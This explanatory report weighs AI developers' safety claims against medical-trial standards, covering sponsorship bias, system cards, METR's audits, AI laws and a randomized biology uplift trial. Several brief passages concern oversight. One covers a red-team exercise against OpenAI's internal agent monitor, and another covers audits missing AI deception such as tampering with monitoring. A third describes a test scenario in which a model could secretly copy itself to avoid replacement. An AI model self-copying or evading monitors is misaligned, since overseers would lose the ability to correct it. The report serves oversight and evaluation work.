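Medical researchers have studied the influence of sponsors for decades. The standard summary is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review from Cochrane, an organisation that compiles evidence on health care. It combines 75 studies that compared more than 8,000 trials. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 27% more likely to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable conclusion.

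Two of the review's results matter for AI. Standard risk-of-bias ratings did not explain the difference between sponsored and other studies, so agencies that used them to judge COVID-19 preprints could have missed much of a sponsor's influence. The review was also inconclusive about harms. Sponsored studies could have been anywhere from about a third less likely to nearly three times as likely as others to report favourable results on harms. AI safety evidence mostly concerns harms, so the review's more precise results on sponsorship are less relevant to it.

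A well-known weakness of these comparisons is that companies may choose to sponsor trials of better drugs, which would make their results more favourable even if money had no influence. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) avoids this problem by using trials that compared the same psychiatric drugs but had different funders. Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, was the sole funder of 14 trials comparing it with Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them. It did better in one of three similar trials with other funding.

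Across all her data, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its maker sponsored the trial than when it was tested against the same drugs without that sponsorship. Sponsorship added 0.17 standard deviations to a baseline advantage of 0.35.

Most of this difference came from selective publication. A sponsor's trial was more likely to reach a journal if the sponsor's drug had done well, and the difference shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials. Dosage, trial length and the kinds of patients explained little of it. The difference was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to refuse trials that researchers had not registered in advance. Registration may have helped, because a trial on a public list is harder to hide, but it was not the only change in those years.

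Sponsorship doesn't always inflate results. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* analysed animal experiments on cholesterol-lowering drugs and found larger benefits in the studies without company money. Even so, 18 of the 19 industry-sponsored papers reached conclusions that favoured the drug, compared with 21 of the 28 others. Lundh and colleagues likewise found that results and conclusions agreed less often in sponsored studies. An official with limited time would do better to read a company's results than its summary of them.

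None of the AI studies described above measured anything comparable. Strauss and colleagues counted topics and citations, and Gnewuch and Ruas counted funders. Bosten and Kleinberg counted affiliations. They leave open whether company authors present their findings differently, and suggest comparing researchers' work from before and after they joined a company. The closest equivalent to Oostrom's method would be for a developer and an outsider to run the same test on the same model, and to repeat this many times across many models.

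Her 49% therefore can't be applied to AI, but the mechanism she identified probably still applies, since it needs only a sponsor that can choose which results to release, as AI developers can. The direction of the error would differ, because a drug company gains from finding an effect, while an AI developer that wants to release a model gains from finding no danger, and a tester can miss a danger by not looking hard enough.

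### What a company's "safe" is worth

A made-up example shows how much the stake should matter to an official. Suppose experience suggests one new model in five is dangerous in some specific way. Of 1,000 such models, 200 are dangerous and 800 safe.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and an independent tester clears 10% of the dangerous models and 95% of the safe ones. The tester then clears 20 dangerous models and 760 safe ones. The chance that a cleared model is dangerous is therefore 20 in 780, or about 2.6%, down from 20% before testing.

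Now suppose the tester works for the developer and doesn't push the models as hard. This tester clears 40% of the dangerous models and, as before, 95% of the safe ones. The cleared group now contains 80 dangerous models and 760 safe ones, so the chance that a cleared model is dangerous is 9.5%. The official still learns something from the company's report, since 9.5% is less than half the 20% chance before testing. But the remaining risk is almost four times as high as after an independent clearance.

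The conflict of interest weakens the company's reports of danger much less than its reports of safety. Its tester flags 120 of the dangerous models and 40 of the safe ones, so a flagged model has a 75% chance of being dangerous, compared with 82% for the independent tester. The conflict has made the company miss dangers without making it invent any, so an official should discount its reassurance much more than its warnings.

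A company's warning may even deserve more trust than an outsider's, because a company is likely to check an embarrassing result repeatedly before publishing it. If those checks reduced the share of safe models wrongly reported as dangerous from 5% to 1%, a model reported as dangerous would have a 94% chance of being dangerous.

All these figures depend on the share of models assumed to be dangerous. If it were only 5%, the company's warning would mean a 39% chance of danger instead of 75%, which would still give the official good reason to look more closely.

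During the pandemic, companies sometimes funded influential trials whose published results went against their interests. Of the 48 most-cited COVID-19 trials with company funding, ten (21%) did not favour the sponsor's product, compared with 10% of such trials on other diseases. Siena and colleagues treat the difference as only suggestive, and COVID-19 drugs may simply have failed more often.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that asbestos companies were among the first to notice damage to their workers' lungs, and that Exxon made accurate predictions of global warming in the 1970s. Neither industry disclosed what it knew. Companies' warnings are valuable because companies are often the first to see a problem, but they may not disclose it, so the lack of a warning is poor evidence that there is no problem.

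### When alarm is also publicity

This reasoning assumes that reporting a danger hurts the company, but in AI it may not. A company that says its new model could help hackers is also telling customers and investors that the model is powerful. Warnings can also influence regulation. Tran and colleagues cite Yew and Judge's argument that technical claims about AI safety can steer oversight towards voluntary standards that favour AI firms.

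If companies gain from alarm, they will raise more false alarms. Suppose the company's tester still misses 40% of dangerous models but now reports danger in 20% of safe ones. It flags 120 dangerous models and 160 safe ones, and the chance that a flagged model is dangerous falls from 75% to 43%. A cleared model is also slightly more likely to be dangerous than before, because the tester clears fewer safe models.

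| Tester | Chance of danger after a clearance | Chance of danger after a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2.6% | 82% |
| Company that misses more dangers | 9.5% | 75% |
| Company that also checks its warnings carefully | 9.2% | 94% |
| Company that also gains from alarm | 11% | 43% |

The objection is good, but it doesn't justify ignoring the warning. A 43% chance of danger is still more than twice the official's initial 20%. It would support further tests and perhaps temporary limits on release, though the case for anything permanent would be much weaker.

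Officials can also consider what a company is warning about. The claim that its model is extremely capable is close to advertising, but admitting that the product has already helped criminals has less obvious commercial appeal. In 2025 Anthropic reported that people had used its Claude models for recruitment fraud, malware and networks of fake social media accounts for political influence. Strauss and colleagues criticise the company for not doing enough research in response, but they rely on its own disclosure. Such reports may help a company's reputation by showing that it is vigilant, but they also invite lawsuits and regulation. The same is true of the security incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026.

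Another clue is whether a company gives up revenue by delaying or restricting a profitable model after finding a danger, which it would be less likely to do for publicity alone. This is not conclusive, since the company may have had other reasons for the delay, such as a shortage of computing power.

A second opinion helps only if its errors differ from the first's. Two testers with unrelated errors would both clear only 2 of the 200 dangerous models and 722 of the 800 safe ones, so a model they both cleared would have about a 0.3% chance of being dangerous. If a company's tester and an academic funded by the company use the same weak setup, they may both clear the same 80 dangerous models. An official would then have two reports, but the chance of danger would still be about 9.5%, the same as with one.

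## Who outside the company can check its claims?

Governments did not have to take Pfizer's word for the result of its vaccine trial. Defenders of company evidence about AI can argue that if Pfizer's stake did not disqualify its trial, a developer's stake should not automatically disqualify its system card, but this argument works only if AI has comparable checks.

### The checks on a vaccine maker

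Pfizer and its partner BioNTech entered their main trial in a public register before they had any results, and published the protocol while the trial was running. The protocol fixed in advance the endpoint, the outcome that would decide whether the vaccine had worked, as COVID-19 with symptoms and a positive laboratory test, starting at least seven days after the second dose. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had already announced that it expected a vaccine to be at least 50% effective. Of the 170 cases in the final count, 162 were in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group, which made the vaccine about 95% effective.

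The companies gave the FDA individual participants' records. FDA staff checked the analysis against those records, published their own assessment and presented it at a public meeting of a committee of outside experts. The FDA could have rejected the application. It authorised the vaccine on 11 December 2020, after its staff had spent three weeks on the data and one day after a journal published the trial.

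The FDA's oversight had gaps. In March 2020 it authorised emergency use of hydroxychloroquine on thin evidence, and withdrew the authorisation in June. It also had no authority over research on masks or school closures, since nobody needs a licence to recommend either. The vaccine trials are therefore a precedent for relying on a company's evidence once a regulator with legal powers has examined it, which is a narrower precedent than the reply needs.

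### The nearest equivalents in AI

Public registers may have reduced sponsors' influence on drug trials. AI evaluations have no register like the one Pfizer used, so a developer can still choose which tests to report after seeing the scores.

In AI safety, the closest thing to a fixed endpoint is a threshold in a company's safety policy, such as a level of ability at which it promises stronger safeguards. The company writes the threshold, can rewrite it, and judges whether a model has reached it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined one such judgment in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A count of confirmed infections is much less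 open to this kind of doubt.

Instead of patient records, someone checking an AI company's claims would want the transcript of every test run, the exact settings, and the model itself. The FDA could not repeat a trial of more than 40,000 people, but anyone with the right model and enough computing power can repeat an AI test, often within days. However, the developer decides who gets the model and in what form.

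AI developers don't need approval from any American agency to release a model. A presidential order in June 2026 set up a scheme for government scrutiny before release, but Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the scheme as voluntary. Drug approval became compulsory in the United States only after a medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026).

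The US government can still stop a model by other means. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes an emergency export-control directive that barred foreign nationals, on national security grounds, from using the two models, after which Anthropic shut them down for everyone. But Anthropic had not needed to prove anything to an agency before releasing them.

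### What system cards disclose and withhold

A typical card contains test scores, selected examples of the model's behaviour, an account of the safeguards and the company's own assessment of risk. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour "low", up from "very low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. It also wrote that METR's external testing was consistent with Anthropic's overall assessment. Readers do not get the complete record of the test runs.

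Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Its researchers read the documents but did not test the models. They found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results because they depended on Anthropic's internal test software, proprietary methods, large computing budgets or settings that the public can't use. The OpenAI and Google cards had similar problems. Anthropic disclosed more than those companies did about how its models compared with competitors' and about contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data.

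Simula also found that a card can include bad news and still seem reassuring. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Mythos 5 and found it about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Anthropic reported this result, but under a headline that Simula considered more reassuring than the evidence. Simula saw similar declines in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5.

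One of Anthropic's safeguards could also have misled outside testers. According to Simula, it lowered the model's performance on some advanced tasks without notifying the user, so a tester who didn't know about it might have mistaken the lower performance for a lack of skill. Anthropic writes in a later version of the card that the safeguard on work to develop advanced AI models now passes requests to one of its Opus models instead.

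Some omissions are justified. Brundage and colleagues note that companies withhold details of how someone might use a model to build chemical or biological weapons, because publishing them could help an attacker. Full publication therefore can't be the whole remedy. Drug regulators, who face a similar problem with trade secrets and patients' privacy, read the confidential material themselves.

### How well companies support their claims

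Two studies have tried to measure how much a reader can check using published documents, and neither result is encouraging. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) graded 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, written by developers and outside testers. On each topic, they gave a report 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a full account.

The reports scored reasonably well on what the testers had evaluated (an average of 1.25) and how (1.15). They scored badly on the testers' access to the model and their resources (0.35), and worse on how the company had chosen and paid them (0.15). No report earned a 2 on either topic. Thirteen of the 20 contained nothing on access, and 17 contained nothing on selection or pay, including every report by METR and AISI in the sample. Staufer and colleagues graded only the reporting, so a low grade doesn't mean the test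 was poor, but it does mean a reader couldn't tell whether a reassuring result came from a month with full access or a few days with the public version.

Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* examined 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment. Only 38.1% were well supported, and 20.1% had no substantiation. Safety claims had the weakest support, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

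The 26.3% figure should not be quoted as a failure rate for OpenAI or Anthropic. It is based on claims from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and from 24 reports by HELM, a project that runs standard tests on many models. Model cards on Hugging Face can be very short, and many come from small teams. The leading companies' system cards run to hundreds of pages and probably support more of their claims.

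In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, but METR thought it had too few respondents and its questions were too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR also had access to five passages missing from the public version of the report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

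### What a public interface allows

Most outside evaluators have never had material like this. Brundage and colleagues found that in December 2025 most had only ordinary user access, through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets software send requests to a model. Through an API, outsiders can rerun public benchmarks, try to get around the safeguards, and compare one company's model with another's. These tests will expose many errors and exaggerations.

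Outsiders can't normally switch off a model's safeguards. If the model refuses to help with a cyberattack, the tester learns that the safeguard worked on that request, but not what the model could do for someone who got past it. Refusals can also distort ordinary benchmark scores. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how Fable 5's safeguards blocked some requests through the API, so evaluators had to count those requests as failures or let an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer them. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, recorded the older model stepping in on about 8% of the tasks in its main index, so part of Fable 5's score came from Opus 4.8.

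A public interface doesn't help outsiders check claims about models the public can't use. Anthropic did not release Mythos 5 publicly, so the only outsiders who could test it were those the company gave access to, such as AISI. The models that Anthropic's own researchers use may be even more advanced. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the most capable of them were unreleased in November 2026.

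### Evaluators with privileged access

Government institutes have had some of the better access. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have tested models before release and found safety problems that developers then fixed, according to Brundage and colleagues. In some of these collaborations, the testers could also see internal documents or the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem. The institutes are more independent than most evaluators because they don't depend on AI companies for their budgets, but they still need the companies' cooperation to get access.

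The access one company gives the same evaluator can vary greatly. When METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September, it had API access for 10 business days and used five tasks. It worked unpaid, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff company computers, office space and much the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors have. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they could not see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models.

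For a separate project, METR spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. It concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders could not have made that estimate from released models alone.

Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. He accepted that the redactions made METR's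 work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give others a roadmap.

It would be unfair to fault METR for the redactions, since the public couldn't see Pfizer's patient records either. Medicine also relies on a trusted body to read secret material. But the FDA has a legal right to that material, while METR sees only what Anthropic agrees to show it. If METR had reached an alarming conclusion, it could have published a warning but could not have stopped anything.

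Redactions are not always this heavy. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions beyond what is noted in the text. METR's *Updates* page also lists a three-week exercise in which a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, attacked the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several new weaknesses. This exercise is close to what an official would want, because the evaluators tested the safeguard itself instead of relying on the company's description.

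### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to accept embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express, reports that as of 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. OpenAI replied that it sought only the redaction of confidential information, not approval over full reports. Anthropic said Reuters' description did not fit all of its discussions, though it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators.

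Anthropic has since set out three tiers of outside evaluators. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier. Anthropic can't veto its findings but can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares the scheme to regulators' practice of stationing examiners inside large banks. The comparison somewhat overstates the evaluators' power, since bank examiners work for an authority that can punish the bank.

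METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that companies give it access to their models and free use of them, which METR also uses for its own research. Accenture, which Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, is less independent. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that nobody who has other significant business with a lab should do this work.

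A reviewer's independence depends on who chooses it as well as who pays it. American drug makers pay fees that fund much of the FDA's review work, but Pfizer could not replace the FDA with a reviewer it liked better. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, so an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism.

Embedded evaluators also need staff who will talk to them. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information, but two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC article republished by Formosa Deportiva. One of the two also said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

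### How thorough an audit would have to be

Brundage and colleagues define an audit as an outside check of a developer's claims and practices, with access to non-public information. "Independently audited" could describe anything from ten days of access to an API to years of work inside a company. They propose four AI Assurance Levels so that readers would know how much an audit could have missed.

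| Level | Length and access | What it could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; API access to several versions, some internal information | Skills that need expert elicitation; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2 | Months; deeper access to the system, internal records, staff interviews | Problems in areas the auditors did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
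| 3 | Several years; full access to models and the right to examine any decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous; inspections of hardware and sites by several independent teams | Evasion methods that nobody has anticipated | Several million dollars a year |

A Level 1 auditor mostly accepts what the company says about itself. At Level 2, auditors repeat a sample of the company's own tests and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use. The proposal recommends Level 1 as a minimum for all advanced developers and Level 2 soon for the leading ones. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought the top two levels were not yet feasible.

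They counted an earlier METR review of an Anthropic risk report among the first Level 1 audits. METR had read an unredacted copy of the report and interviewed key employees. METR's work in autumn 2026 looks closer to Level 2 in length and access, although the limits on model design and the heavy redactions make it an imperfect fit.

Some of the proposal's authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that evaluate AI systems, so they too have a stake in the demand for audits. The cost estimates are very uncertain, but even several million dollars a year is small compared with the cost of developing a leading model, so expense is a weak reason for a large company to refuse. Secrecy is a better reason, and the proposal would address it through secure computers, confidentiality agreements and splitting sensitive material between auditors.

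### Which promises and laws bind

| Arrangement | Does it bind the company? | Does the checker see raw evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord (September 2026) | No | Only if the company agrees |
| Anthropic's agreement with METR (October 2026) | No law requires it | Much of it, with stated exceptions |
| California's SB 53 (since January 2026) | Yes | No; mostly published documents and summaries |
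| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Yes | Not routinely |
| Illinois audit requirement (from 2028) | Yes, once in force | Depends on what auditors can demand |
| EU AI Act (enforcement since August 2026) | Yes | It can, if the Commission uses its powers |

The White House Accord is a one-page document that President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed on 29 September. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Each company can therefore pick its own auditor and agree with that auditor on what to examine.

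After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that the signatories had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and would aim to have their board committees meet by 31 January 2027 (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The announcement makes the promise easier to track but adds no penalty for breaking it.

California's law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, release a report with each new advanced model, describe any part that outside evaluators played, and notify the state of serious incidents. It also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The law's penalties give developers a reason not to lie in a system card, but no state official has to rerun their tests or read the transcripts before a model is released. New York's law has similar disclosure and incident-reporting requirements.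 Illinois goes further by requiring audits, though a developer could train and replace several models before the audits begin in 2028.

The European Union comes closest to having the powers of a drug regulator. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models or have independent experts do so, and ask for access through an API or to the source code. It can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also send the Commission a safety report for each of their most advanced models.

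It isn't yet clear how thorough these checks will be. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note that the code calls for external evaluators to have "appropriate" access without defining it, and that evaluators often get limited access, little information and little time. Companies also don't need the Commission's approval before they sell a model. The Commission can order a dangerous model off the market, but its staff must first find a reason to look at it. Pfizer, by contrast, had to bring its evidence to the FDA before it could sell its vaccine.

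## Is there anything like a clinical trial for AI risk?

If AI developers had to submit evidence to a regulator before a launch, they could offer test scores, transcripts and expert opinion, but nothing like Pfizer's count of COVID-19 cases. This is why critics of the pandemic comparison say that AI research lacks outcome data, meaning records of what happened to people or systems. The critics are mostly right, although researchers have now run a randomised trial on one of the gravest risks.

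### What a trial supplies

In spring 2020 many guidelines advised against giving steroids to COVID-19 patients, but some hospitals gave them to as many as half their patients. In the RECOVERY trial, Horby, Lim and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 6,425 patients in British hospitals to the steroid dexamethasone or to usual care alone. Within 28 days, 482 of the 2,104 patients assigned to dexamethasone had died (22.9%), compared with 1,110 of the 4,321 assigned to usual care (25.7%). Adjusted for age, the death rate was 17% lower with the drug, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) of 7% to 25%. Among patients on ventilators, 29.3% died with the drug and 41.4% without it. Patients who needed no oxygen got no clear benefit.

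Random assignment matters because doctors don't normally choose treatments by chance. If they had given dexamethasone mainly to the sickest patients, the drug would have looked deadly. Deaths are also easy to count, and nobody has to argue about what they mean. Finally, the patients were largely independent of one another. A death in Leeds had almost no bearing on whether a particular patient in Bristol would survive, so each new patient added information.

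RECOVERY had weaknesses. Patients and staff knew who was getting the drug, and *Interventions for treatment of COVID-19*, a continuously updated review, rated the dexamethasone comparison at high risk of bias. Knowing the treatment biases the results less when the outcome is death than when patients report how they feel. The preprint, *Effect of Dexamethasone in Hospitalized Patients with COVID-19*, also had lower death counts (454 and 1,065) than the journal article but reached the same conclusion.

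According to *Hydroxychloroquine and dexamethasone in COVID-19*, the same team's leaders announced that hydroxychloroquine had failed, then announced eleven days later that dexamethasone worked. Doctors had been too hopeful about hydroxychloroquine and too wary of dexamethasone, and random assignment corrected both errors within three months of the first patient joining the trial.

### Test scores as stand-ins for harm

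A surrogate endpoint is a measure researchers use in place of the outcome that matters, usually because it is quicker or safer to collect. For example, an antibody level can stand in for protection from illness. Surrogates can mislead badly, as when hydroxychloroquine stopped the virus from multiplying in laboratory cells but did not reduce deaths among patients.

A surrogate becomes useful once someone has measured its link to the real outcome. Regulators accepted antibody levels as part of the evidence for giving Pfizer's vaccine to children aged 5 to 11 because a large trial in older people had already shown that the vaccine prevented illness.

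Most AI evaluations are surrogates whose link to harm nobody has measured. In one kind of test, for example, a model answers expert questions about viruses. The fear is that someone will use the model to make and release a dangerous virus. That person would have to get correct answers out of the model, recognise the wrong ones, obtain the materials, and do delicate work by hand. If a new model scores twice as high as the last one, officials can't work out how much the chance of an attack has changed.

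Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that the usual methods don't study people using the model. Benchmarks test the model alone, and when companies recruit people, they mostly ask them to grade answers. Google, for example, had experts judge its Gemini models' responses to 50 adversarial questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

In red-teaming, testers try to make a model produce harmful material and usually stop once it does. They rarely check what a user could have found with a search engine instead. Red-teaming therefore doesn't measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with their other tools.

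Even a study of uplift needs a surrogate, because researchers cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend harmless substitute tasks. They want researchers to show that results on a substitute predict results on similar tasks, for example by explaining more than a quarter of the variation in them. This standard is modest, and researchers must still assume that results on harmless tasks predict results on the harmful one.

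Tests of how a model tends to behave have the same weakness. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, examine tests that describe a situation to a model and ask what it would do. Such tests need construct validity, which means that they measure what they are meant to measure. A questionnaire on extraversion has construct validity only if people who score high are outgoing in daily life.

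Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young give the example of a questionnaire in which a model reads that its developer will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, then answers whether it would. An AI agent, a model with tools that let it act on a computer, might instead find the news in one email among lunch plans, a fire-safety policy and a list of files, and nobody would ask it whether it would copy itself. They think the questionnaire answer is a poor guide to what the agent would do, though they concede that the evidence so far is preliminary.

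AI safety researchers rarely study people or systems in use. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) identified 2,182 AI safety papers among the 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Only 1.1% of the safety papers, about 24, included studies of people, and 0.8% drew on deployed systems, while 93.8% used automated metrics. In AI ethics, 10.5% of papers studied people and 4.8% drew on deployed systems.

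Silva used a language model to sort papers by their titles and abstracts, so the count will have missed some studies of people. Silva also defined safety narrowly and left out system cards and papers that no conference had accepted. But even if the true share were five times Silva's figure, only about one safety paper in 20 would be a study of people.

### A trial of AI help in the laboratory

The most important exception is a biology trial run in summer 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, help beginners with the skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence.

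The trial recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, which screen for dangerous requests, so the trial tested how useful the models were, not how strong those safeguards were.

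Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks with non-dangerous materials, and nobody gave them instructions or told them which supplies to use. The main measure of success was completing the three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus.

The design had many of the protections of a good drug trial. Hong and colleagues registered their plan before the work began, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from. The researchers lowered the passing mark for the virus task after the sessions had ended, but before they knew who had used AI. Changing it after seeing each group's results would have been a serious problem.

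Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal. With so few successes, the data were compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters, multiplying it by 2.6, or anything in between.

The AI group did better on most other measures. It had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also split the work into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

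Pooling the results from all five tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied a beginner's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.4. The 95% interval ran from 0.74, a moderate hindrance, to 2.62. They estimated an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all. However, they chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned one.

The small effect needs explaining because leading models had already outperformed experts on written biology tests. Some possible reasons appear in the participants' chat records. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often got DNA sequences and supplies wrong for the assembly task, and beginners would have had trouble noticing these errors. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single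 model, perhaps because videos show the hand movements.

Over the eight weeks, participants with access to the models came to see the models as less helpful, while those without access grew more confident that the models would have helped them.

### How many people the trial needed

Power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Before the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of people would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. On those assumptions, about 75 people per group would give 90% power. But the tasks were much harder than they had expected, and the success rate without AI was about a third of what they had assumed.

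Suppose AI really doubled the success rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%. Researchers conventionally aim for 80% power and accept a 5% chance of finding an effect where none exists. The number of people needed in each group is then roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. With rates of 0.066 and 0.132, the formula gives about 317 people per group, and a slightly more exact version gives 320. A trial that could reliably detect a doubling would therefore need about 640 people, more than four times as many as took part.

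This calculation allows for the possibility that AI makes people perform worse. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which can detect only improvement and requires fewer people, but they would still have needed about 250 per group.

The required size depends heavily on how large an effect the researchers want to detect:

| True effect of AI | Success rate with AI | People needed per group |
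|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 9.2% | about 1,640 |
| 2 times | 13.2% | about 320 |
| 3 times | 19.8% | about 100 |
| 5 times | 33% | about 35 |

This is consistent with Hong and colleagues' own calculation that their trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2, which here means a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12.4%. If AI had nearly doubled the success rate, the trial would have had an almost two-in-three chance of missing it.

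The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that AI gave no help, but good evidence against a very large effect. Vaccaro and colleagues advise researchers to plan for the smallest increase that would matter for safety, and give a fivefold increase as an example. The trial would almost certainly have detected an increase that large, so its result can reassure an official who worries only about fivefold increases, but not one who worries about a doubling.

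Statistics can't show which official is right. If 1,000 beginners attempted the three tasks, doubling the success rate would mean about 132 successes instead of 66. Whether that is tolerable depends on how many people would try and how much harm one of them could do.

Vaccaro and colleagues also argue that safety studies should aim for 95% power, because missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. Detecting a doubling with that much power would take about 530 people per group.

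RECOVERY could grow more easily than a laboratory trial because hospitals were already admitting the patients it enrolled. Its organisers could not estimate the right sample size at the start, so they kept enrolling patients and chose a target without knowing the results. A laboratory trial has to recruit, train and pay every participant. With 640 people attending 39 four-hour sessions, it would need about 100,000 hours of laboratory time, which is expensive for a university but not for a company that trains leading AI models.

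### How far the laboratory result reaches

The trial showed most clearly that a model's high score on a written test can greatly overstate how much it helps a beginner in the lab. Most AI evaluations lack evidence linking a surrogate measure, such as a test score, to the real outcome. This trial measured that link and found it was weak.

The result doesn't cover trained biologists, who can spot a model's mistakes and ask better questions, or skilled AI users, since participants had only four hours of training. The models dated from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. They point out that newer tools designed for biology make fewer errors when analysing sequences and writing protocols.

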